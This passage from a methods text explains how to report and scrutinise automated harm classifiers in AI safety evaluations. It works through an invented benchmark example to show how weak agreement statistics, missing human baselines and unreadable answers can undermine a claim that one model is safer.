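*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, is more specific. To earn full credit, a developer must name the grading model, describe any modifications and include an example prompt. The developer must also report whether anyone validated the grader against people or another automated grader. If so, the report must give an agreement statistic and state whether the comparison covered all the responses. A developer that did no validation can still earn full credit for that criterion by explaining why.

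The standard requires a report to state how well human raters agree only when humans do the grading, so a report on an automated grader can comply without a human baseline. The standard's example answer gives a rank correlation of about 0.8 between the automated grader and three experts on 192 of 1,920 responses. That would be weak evidence for harm scores, because a grader can rank responses well and still score them all too severely.

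IMDA calls it crucial that human experts check a sample of an automated evaluator's work, and the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) similarly concludes that LLM judges are necessary but need careful design and human calibration. The longer list above mainly adds the label table, the human baseline, the breakdowns and the missing verdicts, the items most likely to change a reader's conclusion.

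### Applying the list to an invented report

Suppose a research team writes that its benchmark's classifier "agrees with human raters on 94% of responses (alpha = 0.75)". The team reports that 12% of Model A's responses and 9% of Model B's were harmful, based on 1,000 responses from each model, and concludes that Model B is safer.

When a reader asks for the missing items, the authors supply the label table. The validation sample was 75 randomly selected requests from the benchmark, with two responses from each model to each request.

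| | Human label: harmful | Human label: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier label: harmful | 32 | 10 | 42 |
| Classifier label: harmless | 8 | 250 | 258 |
| Total | 40 | 260 | 300 |

The authors also report an interval for alpha of 0.60 to 0.88, which they got by resampling whole requests. The classifier caught 19 of 20 harmful responses about weapons, 10 of 12 about harassment and 3 of 8 about self-harm. It gave no readable answer for 10 of Model A's 1,000 responses and 50 of Model B's, and the authors counted all of these as harmless. They have no figure for agreement among the human raters.

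The classifier clearly detects harm. Its alpha is 0.75, whereas a program that always answers "harmless" would have an alpha slightly below zero, despite agreeing with people on 87% of these responses. But the interval for the classifier's alpha extends below 0.667, so the sample does not show that it meets even Krippendorff's lower standard. Without a human baseline, we also can't tell whether 0.75 is close to what people achieve.

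The report supports a rough estimate for Model A. Correcting the raw rate of 12% for the classifier's 80% sensitivity and 96% specificity gives about 11%, with an interval of roughly 6% to 15% before allowing for shared requests. This is precise enough to judge whether Model A often produces harmful responses, provided that the classifier makes errors at the same rates on Model A's outputs as on the whole sample.

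The data do not support the claim that Model B is safer. If both models were equally harmful, a difference of about three percentage points in the classifier's specificity could produce the whole gap, and about 130 harmless responses per model are too few to rule out such a difference. The unreadable answers are a bigger problem. If all of them were harmful, the raw rates would be 13% for Model A and 14% for Model B, which reverses the order. Human raters could label those 60 responses in an afternoon.

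This classifier is also unsuitable for screening outputs on its own. It missed one harmful response in five, and the true miss rate could be about one in three, since the interval for sensitivity is about 65% to 90%. On self-harm, it missed five of eight. Eight cases are too few for a precise estimate (the interval for sensitivity is 14% to 69%), but even 69% would be unacceptable for a tool meant to protect people at risk.
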